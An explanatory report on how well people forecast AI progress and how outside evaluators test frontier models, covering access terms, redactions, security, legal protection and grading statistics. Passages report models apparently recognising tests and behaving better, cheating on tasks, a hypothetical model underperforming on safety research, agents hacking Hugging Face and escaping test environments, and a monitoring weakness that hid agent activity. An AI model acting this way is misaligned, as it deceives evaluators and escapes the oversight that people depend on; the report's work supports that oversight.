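Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of actual progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his estimate, things company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

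Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI agents would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three hours, but agents reached that level in April.

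Todd was on the panel and is open about his own mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Todd's article is a useful but informal check on the idea that AI is overhyped. He chose which forecasts to discuss and compared each with the outcome, without calculating an overall score. The questions also overlap, since better models raise benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue together. Anyone who underestimated the models would have underestimated all three, so these misses are closer to one big error than three separate ones. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

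Experts don't consistently outperform superforecasters either. One of the least accurate forecasts in the article came from more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

The verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check, because they mostly make public remarks without probabilities and choose what to talk about. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as misses. Three of the misses were predictions by heads of AI companies, including one by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code. Futurism's *Today Is the Day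 Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) adds another miss by Anthropic's head of security, who expected AI "employees" with their own company accounts within a year.

This contradicts Todd less than it seems to. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as only slightly too optimistic. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. For someone planning safety tests, being a year early might do much less harm than being three years late.

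### Whether insiders know more

People who work in the AI industry so far don't seem to forecast AI differently from other experts, though they should if inside knowledge explains why some people forecast it better. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs, it found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, only slightly more than chance would produce. Superforecasters differed from experts more often, and usually expected less progress when they did.

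This is a weak test of inside knowledge, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies. Someone who has used an unreleased model knows something that an engineer at an ordinary software firm doesn't, and the industry group's average could hide the effect of that knowledge. Confidentiality rules may also stop her from explaining her forecast to the rest of the panel.

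Some outsiders have forecast AI progress well. In a survey for the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, 421 people made predictions about AI in 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and few had more than five years' experience in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Months later, most of LEAP's panelists still expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026. The volunteers were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, but they underestimated the score on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points (they predicted 62%, and the result was 82%) and revenue by nearly half.

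Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They weren't neutral, since these views gave them reason to expect fast progress. Progress was fast in 2025, and the same group might do badly in a slow year. Still, their results show that someone who follows the subject closely can predict benchmark scores well without working at an AI company.

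### Forecasts of danger

The AI Digest survey also covered risk, where the forecasters did worse. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models in several areas during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.26, no better than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

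According to Epoch AI, many forecasters doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. Some also thought OpenAI would avoid admitting to greater danger. This suspicion may have been reasonable, but it made their forecasts less accurate.

The ratings are also a poor measure of real danger because OpenAI decides them, so even a panel that is independent of the developer can end up forecasting what the developer will say. The survey's fourth question, about models' ability to persuade people, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

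Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to check against outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, and waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle it. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If it survived, that would be almost no evidence for either group, because survival would be 97% likely on the experts' view and 99.6% likely on the superforecasters'.

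The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions, which have known answers, with their views on long-term risk and found almost no correlation. Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters therefore does little to settle how large the long-term risk is. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which may help. For now, a panel's estimate of catastrophic risk summarizes informed opinion, and nobody can check its accuracy.

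### A volunteer panel

Q16, a public benefit corporation, announced a volunteer panel in 2026 to assess AI capability every quarter. Q16's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* argues that the public shouldn't rely on the heads of AI companies for this, because they have a clear conflict of interest. Volunteers can take one or more of three roles. Panelists fill in a short questionnaire once a quarter, which might take a few hours. Scouts collect evidence such as papers and incidents, and add a line on why each matters. Writers help turn the panel's answers into a free public report. Scouts and writers give an hour or two a week, mostly in the two weeks after each quarter ends.

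Q16 has a rule that panelists should not work for any of the companies they assess. The rule doesn't mention shares, past jobs or research grants, and it doesn't cover scouts, who may have considerable influence because they choose much of the evidence. The whole panel could miss anything the scouts overlook, which would be another source of correlated error.

The panel's first full cycle was due to run from 1 to 31 October 2026, after a practice round in September. No results seem to have been public by early December, so the panel's accuracy can't be judged yet. It may be hard to judge even with results, unless Q16 also asks for dated predictions, because later events won't give a definite answer to "How capable is AI now?"

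The wording of a panel's questions also matters. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. The average answer for the fastest was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, just as expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. Because the institute had published the exact questions, unpaid readers on an online forum were able to spot the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

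A panel that meets regularly can revise its forecasts. In spring 2026, LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported that both groups expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had nine months earlier.

### Choosing forecasters and choosing testers

Superforecasters have no obvious financial reason to play down AI, yet they underestimated its progress more than people who work on it did. Barring company staff from a panel therefore removes one source of bias but doesn't make the remaining members well informed. A panel could exclude company staff but let them submit evidence, so that panelists learn what insiders know.

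A forecasting panel should be selective about whose forecasts it combines. The prediction site Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots practically tied with ten professionals, trailing by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. People may not behave like bots, but adding hundreds of weaker forecasters to a strong panel could easily make it worse.

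A weak forecaster pulls a panel's estimate in the wrong direction, but a weak tester can still help a testing pool, because they may find a flaw that everyone else missed. Sorting out their invalid reports takes time, but those reports don't cancel out the valid ones.

Forecasting and red teaming also take different skills, and someone good at one may be bad at the other. A superforecaster, for example, might be very good at estimating how often criminals will try to misuse a chatbot but not know how to get past its filters. Testers can also examine the model itself. The people who doubted that AI could help a beginner with biological weapons were guessing from what they had read, while an evaluator with the right expertise and access to the model could have tested it on the relevant tasks.

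## What contracted evaluators are given, and what individuals would need

An expert testing a model may learn things a forecaster could only guess at, but how much she learns depends on what the developer gives her. Organisations that developers already invite to test models have disclosed a good deal about their access, which gives some idea of what individual evaluators would need.

### Four days with Astra

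The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers the conditions evaluators should work under and what they should disclose. SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it follows each part.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the planned release, and for one without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if someone got past its protections. It discloses which versions it tested, how long it had them and whether that access was enough to judge the risk. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but payment can never depend on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own reports. Developers see the reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but can't remove a finding because it makes them look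 bad. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether that affects its conclusions.

All of this requires the developer's cooperation. AEF-1 sets 20 business days for testing. SecureBio disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five days to test the Astra model and that it received four.

An evaluator pool could partly make up for such a short window by using more people. Twenty-five people working for four days put in as many hours as five people working for 20 days. This suits work that testers can split up, such as putting a long list of laboratory questions to the model. It helps less when each step depends on the last. The CAISI team at first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless, and had to analyse them further before combining them into an attack. Extra people might not have made this faster. The developer would also have to give 25 people access to an unreleased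 model at short notice, and many of them may be busy with other jobs that week.

Disclosing the shortfall still helps, because a reader who knows that SecureBio had only four days can be more cautious about a reassuring result. A freelancer could easily do the same by listing the version she tested, the hours she spent and anything she requested but didn't get.

SecureBio's principles include publishing its own reports, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current work for the company, a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. If an established organisation has to earn those terms, a freelancer negotiating alone would probably get worse ones.

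### What METR saw, and where it disagreed

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed public records of what an outside reviewer received. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own initiative in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic and the full text of the report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. It asked for more information on over two dozen points and discussed them with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also drew on tests it had already run for other purposes.

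METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought some of the reasoning was weak. One of its two main objections was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's behavioural tests as tests and behaved better because of it. METR's own results added to this doubt. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, but it hadn't checked both models the same way.

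The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It relied mostly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

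METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who advises before a release can't rely on that evidence.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic had already settled three other points in private, for example by confirming that the model had done badly on a test whose results the report didn't give.

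The five hidden passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and the employees' original answers were in a document Anthropic had published, so a freelancer with the right expertise could have made both main objections from public sources. But she would also have raised some points that Anthropic had good answers to, and without a way to ask, she might have published them as flaws. Being able to question staff may therefore be more useful to a reviewer than seeing the hidden passages.

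Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but didn't. The only redaction was a minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about how the model was trained. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

### What METR's independence rests on

METR's finances make it less dependent on developers than most contracted evaluators are. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it receives free computing and that its staff have personal ties to people at the companies.

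Access may influence METR more than money does. In summer 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they wrote and what they left out.

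In the earlier model of an evaluator who softens her reports, F was the future fees she could lose. For METR, F is future access, which can matter just as much to people who care about preventing accidents. An evaluator in a large pool who expects to work with a given developer only once has less to lose, at least if the developer can't punish the rest of the pool for what she writes.

### Working inside the company

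Documents can't show whether a company's safeguards work in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dangers from AI agents working inside a company depend on details such as what the agents are allowed to do and who checks on them. These details change constantly, so an outsider testing a copy of the system can't be sure it matches the real one.

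In March 2026, several months before Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, making monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR thought this would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, one person from METR and one from Redwood also found new weaknesses in three weeks.

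These exercises are the best evidence that individuals can do useful work inside a company. Neither exercise needed a large team, but METR already had a relationship with the developer, and each of its two evaluators had three weeks to learn how the system worked.

The Hugging Face investigation was harder. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the model involved and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. More people might have helped by dividing up the transcripts.

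### Accenture and the October update

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is much larger. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreement yet on what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

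Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* adds that Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude, and that it expected its work with AI partners including Anthropic to more than double in a year. An alarming report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

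Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed in October. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside organisations. At the first level, which SecureBio has, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without permission, although Anthropic can redact some details. The third, which METR's six embedded staff have, adds access close to an employee's. Even these staff can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, though Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share design details when a risk question depends on them.

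Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't turn its examiners away, Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

OpenAI's November agreements give outside evaluators less access than METR has at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR proposed a broad survey but will instead look for misbehaviour in one large training run. The blogger thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently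 fired see these terms as a retreat from that promise.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a more ambitious arrangement, in which evaluators would work inside the company continuously and see whatever staff doing similar risk assessments can see. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take serious unresolved problems to the board. Few freelancers could commit to that for long, but a pool of them might supply extra people for a particular question while a permanent team provides continuity.

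### Arguments over what to publish

The more confidential information a company shares with evaluators, the more the two sides may dispute what can be published. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic replied that this account didn't match all its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

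A company's formal power to cut material from a review is a poor guide to how much it will cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it, but Anthropic cut nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published sixteen days later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The earlier review used only a written report, while the later one used unreleased test scores and interviews with researchers, so Anthropic had far more to redact.

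Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. His argument is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the public can't tell how much of the hidden evidence was dangerous.

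The public still learned something new from METR's access. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

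### What company staff can notice

Some problems are much easier to find from inside the company. Anthropic's staff scanned Opus 4.6's training tasks for anything that might reward the model for seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks, so staff did a basic manual check that these looked no worse than the rest. They also knew that one of their experiments had faults, and that the model was probably worse at hiding suspicious tasks in its normal work than the report suggested. Anthropic privately told METR about the failed scans and the faulty experiment, which is how METR learned of them.

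People who work with a model every day may also notice problems that no test was designed to detect. Suppose that a company's engineers find a model oddly careless when it helps with safety research. They give it matched coding tasks, and it completes 40% of those described as safety research and 50% of the others. Outsiders with access to the model could run the same comparison, but they would first need a reason to look for the gap. If the tasks were independent, they would need about 390 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, which a pool of evaluators could manage.

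The engineers could then check the training records to see when the gap first appeared. Outsiders rarely see such records, although OpenAI agreed in November to give some of them to Apollo and METR.

A company decides what to investigate and what to publish, so readers can't tell what else its staff have noticed. An evaluator pool could ask developers for a list of odd model behaviour that employees have reported, then choose which reports to investigate.

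### What individuals could do with each kind of access

| Access | What an individual could assess | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Answers and safeguards in normal use | An account, and assurance that the company won't ban or sue her |
| Unreleased model, or one with safeguards lowered | Dangerous abilities | An identity check and a secure place to run tests |
| Internal risk reports | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | Relevant expertise and a way to question staff |
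| Staff and live systems | Whether monitoring works and the company keeps its promises | Company equipment and several weeks |
| Model internals | How the model produces its behaviour | Specialist skills, computing power and very tight security |

A large pool of evaluators can most easily start with the public product. A pharmacist can ask a chatbot about drug doses without being vetted, and she tests the same product that patients use. But she may not know exactly which version she is using, and the company could change it before anyone repeats her test.

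Testing a model for dangerous abilities requires more than an ordinary account. Someone checking whether a model could help a beginner make a virus needs the version without safeguards, because she can learn little about the model's abilities from a refusal. She also needs to know enough biology to judge its answers. Few people have the right background, so open recruitment would add less to a pool of evaluators here than it would for testing a public product.

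A pool could have many more people review risk reports. METR's experience suggests that a good reader can find weak arguments without seeing much secret material. Ten reviewers could each write down their objections separately, and one person could then put the combined list to the company. The company's staff wouldn't have to answer the same question ten times, and reviewers could drop objections that turn out to be wrong.

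Access to internals lets an evaluator see the calculations inside a model, retrain it or copy its weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who stole this access might take the weights or plant a hidden flaw. Individuals can already do work that needs this access on models whose weights anyone can download, and a pool could use those models to see who is good at it. But what individuals learn from them may not apply to a company's most advanced model, which could have been trained quite differently.

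### Secrets, vetting and secure rooms

As a pool of evaluators grows, so does the chance that at least one of them will leak a secret, just as the chance that at least one will find a flaw does. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking something important, either on purpose or because a criminal breaks into their laptop. With six people, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%. With fifty, it is about 22%. A pool should therefore restrict the most sensitive work to a few members, even if it lets anyone test the public product.

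METR, a specialist organisation, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they got no sensitive information. A freelancer working alone has no security team to detect such attacks.

Other fields let outsiders inspect confidential material without taking it away. In US patent cases, experts read a company's source code on a secure computer, can't take copies, and leave a record of every visit. Some health researchers analyse patient data in a closed system whose staff check the results before releasing them. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, where they can read files but not change them. A pool of evaluators could rent a few such rooms near the big developers, although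 this would exclude people who can't travel.

International nuclear inspectors need the consent of the country they inspect, partly to protect industrial secrets, and AI developers will want a similar say over who evaluates them. A developer could then reject a known critic and describe it as a security decision. It would be safer for the pool, or a government body, to vet people's identities and backgrounds, and to make the developer give a reason for any refusal.

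Some security rules would also make freelancers less independent. Reuters reports that companies have discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. In the earlier model, having ten clients made a freelancer much more willing to be frank, and these rules could leave her with one. She would also need compensation during a waiting period, when a salaried METR employee would still be paid. METR's embedded team is cut off from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, which protects secrets but leaves fewer people to spot the team's mistakes.

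### When the test itself is dangerous

In 2026 some AI models caused real damage during testing. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Charnock and colleagues describe three cases in which errors in the test setup let Anthropic's models reach the internet and enter other organisations' systems. A similar incident involving a Meta model came to light in August. Even companies with large security teams had these incidents, so a freelancer shouldn't run such tests on her own computer.

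Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the company's highest danger rating (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements. OpenAI also plans to share some of its security procedures with the outside partners that help run its test environments, according to SiliconANGLE.

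Under Anthropic's terms for METR, the six embedded staff must work on company hardware and have signed binding agreements about what they may reveal. Members of an evaluator pool would probably have to accept the same terms, and the pool or the developer should provide the test environment. If a model escapes through a flaw in that environment while a freelancer is following the developer's instructions, the developer should be liable, because the freelancer had no way to check for the flaw. The contract needs to specify this before testing starts.

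### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a public chatbot without an invitation may be breaking its terms of use. The company could close her account or, in principle, sue her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to close the accounts of, or sue, people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. The promise not to close accounts may matter more in practice than the promise not to sue, because a tester who loses her account can't finish her work.

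US legal protections for outside testers were mostly designed for computer security research and fit AI testing badly. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers security flaws, so it may not help someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist answers. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from that law. The next regular review of exemptions is due in 2027.

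An invited evaluator has a contract but faces other legal problems. A court can demand her records. After the bank Capital One was hacked, a US court made it hand over its security consultant's report. SecureBio takes legal advice on export controls, which can restrict sending dangerous technical information abroad. A freelancer in another country who emails her biology results to a colleague abroad might break such a law without knowing it exists. A pool could employ a lawyer for all its members, none of whom could easily afford one alone.

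The researchers' letter from September also asks for protection from retaliation. For a freelancer, retaliation might just mean that no developer invites her again, and it would be almost impossible for her to prove that this was retaliation. A rule that lets someone other than the developer assign evaluators would protect her better than a right to sue.

### Taking part without having control

Research on African evaluation projects and on joint tests by governments has found that taking part did not give participants control over the evaluation. Recruiting testers from many countries could therefore make an assessment look more independent than it is.

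The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a network through which governments already test together. Kenya is the only African country among the network's ten members. Membership gives Kenya a chance to influence how the network measures AI, but it doesn't oblige any developer to give Kenyan testers a model or change one that fails in Swahili.

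Suppose a pool hires twenty Kenyan nurses to test a health chatbot. If the developer has already picked the questions, the nurses can only report how the chatbot answers them. They might know that patients often ask about mixing herbal remedies with malaria drugs, but they couldn't add that to the test. To have real influence, they would need to help choose the questions, see how the developer scores the answers, and be free to publish if the developer ignores them. Singapore's bias exercise gave experts some of this control by letting those in each country choose the kinds of bias that worried them most.

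## Checking the evaluators' work

An evaluator with good access and the freedom to publish can still be careless or wrong. A small firm can rely partly on its staff knowing each other's work, but members of a large pool may never meet, so the pool needs formal checks. Suppose the pool assigns a pharmacist to test a new version of a health chatbot for dangerous dosing advice. The checks on her work would start before she sees the chatbot, and their results would affect which assignments she gets later.

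### Before the testing starts

The pool might first ask an applicant to grade 20 old chatbot answers whose faults are already known. If she gets 18 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A test this short can therefore screen out very weak applicants but can't rank good ones, and a certificate based on one would have the same weakness.

The evaluator then writes down what she will ask, how many times, and what will count as a dangerous answer. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 5% of questions about doses, however she words them. If she tries 20 wordings with 50 questions each, there is a better than even chance that at least one wording will get dangerous answers 12% of the time or more. Reporting only that wording would make the chatbot look more than twice as dangerous as it is. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer could instead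 report only the wording that looked safest.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, gives similar advice in *Best Practice*, its 2026 guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends that evaluators get their experiments and a draft of the report approved before they start working with the model. They can still adjust their prompts, but only on questions they won't use for the final result. As a starting point, the guidance suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators should also keep full logs, record the settings they tried and dropped, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

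The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, which include much of the work best suited to a pool. It also doesn't specify which steps an evaluator with little money should put first, a problem most freelancers will face. People in the field also don't agree on how much testing is enough. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that different firms' results are hard to compare without a shared standard.

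Red teaming doesn't fit a fixed plan well, because a good tester follows up whatever looks odd. The pharmacist could both red-team the chatbot and ask it planned questions, but she should report the results separately, since only the planned questions can show how often it fails.

### When two people grade the same answers

The pool gives the same 100 of the chatbot's answers to the pharmacist and to a second pharmacist, without telling either about the other. Both call the same 10 answers harmful and the same 80 harmless. They disagree on the remaining 10, with each calling five harmful that the other calls harmless.

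They agree on 90% of the answers, which sounds impressive. But each called 15 answers harmful and 85 harmless, and if they had given out those labels at random they would still have agreed about 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The raw counts are worth publishing too, because the pharmacists agreed on only half of the 20 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

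Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they know about a person's preferences, two annotators agreed on one question 97.75% of the time, yet their kappa was −0.010. Both annotators gave nearly every case the same label but disagreed about which cases were exceptions, and the exceptions are usually what matter in safety testing.

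When several people grade each answer, a majority vote counts every grader equally, even though some are better than others. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each grader's reliability, even when the right answers are unknown. It usually starts with the majority verdicts and calculates how often each grader would be wrong if those verdicts were true. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the graders who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

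Suppose that 20% of answers are harmful. The method estimates that the pharmacist flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, while two weaker graders each flag 60% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones. The pharmacist calls an answer harmful and the other two call it harmless, so a majority vote would pass it. Her verdict multiplies the odds of harm by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and each of theirs multiplies them by 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. The odds started at 1 to 4, so they end at about 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance that the answer is harmful.

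The method assumes that graders make mistakes independently of one another. If most of the graders share a false belief about a drug, it will treat them as reliable and rate a pharmacist who knows better as less reliable. Including some answers that the pool has already checked makes this less likely.

### How much experts disagree

It is much harder to judge whether a safety argument is convincing than whether a dose is wrong. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a similar kind of judgement in *TASTE*, where experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a colleague agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

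The researchers then discussed their scores with a partner and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared the revised preferences with those of people who had a different partner. Agreement was 68% where a researcher reported strong confidence, but those cases were less than a fifth of the total, and agreement across all confidence levels was 49%. Discussion alone therefore didn't bring people closer to colleagues outside the conversation. Agreement reached an estimated 77% only on a final set of 92 pairs, for which the researchers also required a clear gap between the two scores.

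About a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, the text was confusing, or someone didn't know about earlier research. More careful reading could fix many of these. Another 44% arose because people had different expectations about what would work or weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. These are real differences of opinion rather than mistakes, and averaging the judgments would hide them. If six of ten reviewers think a developer's safety case is sound, the report should give that figure and explain what the other four object to.

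These ten researchers probably disagreed more than a pool's reviewers would, because they had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion and some proposals were outside their specialism. But low agreement on such questions is common. When people compared research proposals for *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), their agreement was 0.238 on a measure similar to kappa.

### Estimating what everyone missed

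So far the checks have concerned answers that somebody chose to look at. To estimate how many flaws nobody has found, the pool can send two teams to search the same version of the chatbot separately. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws there are, its 24 finds imply a total of 60:

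30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that every report is valid, that the chatbot didn't change between the searches, and that the teams worked independently. It also assumes that the flaws one team found were no easier than average for the other team to find. Even if these assumptions hold, chance could easily move the estimate by 15 in either direction. Sorting errors could also change it: if staff wrongly merged two pairs of similar flaws, the true overlap is 10 and the estimate rises to 72.

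Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the chatbot has 100 flaws, but 40 of them appear only in languages that neither team speaks. Of the other 60, one team finds half and the other finds 40%, with the same overlap as before. The estimate is still 60, so the evaluators would conclude that 18 flaws remain when the real number is 58. Differences in difficulty have a similar but milder effect, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

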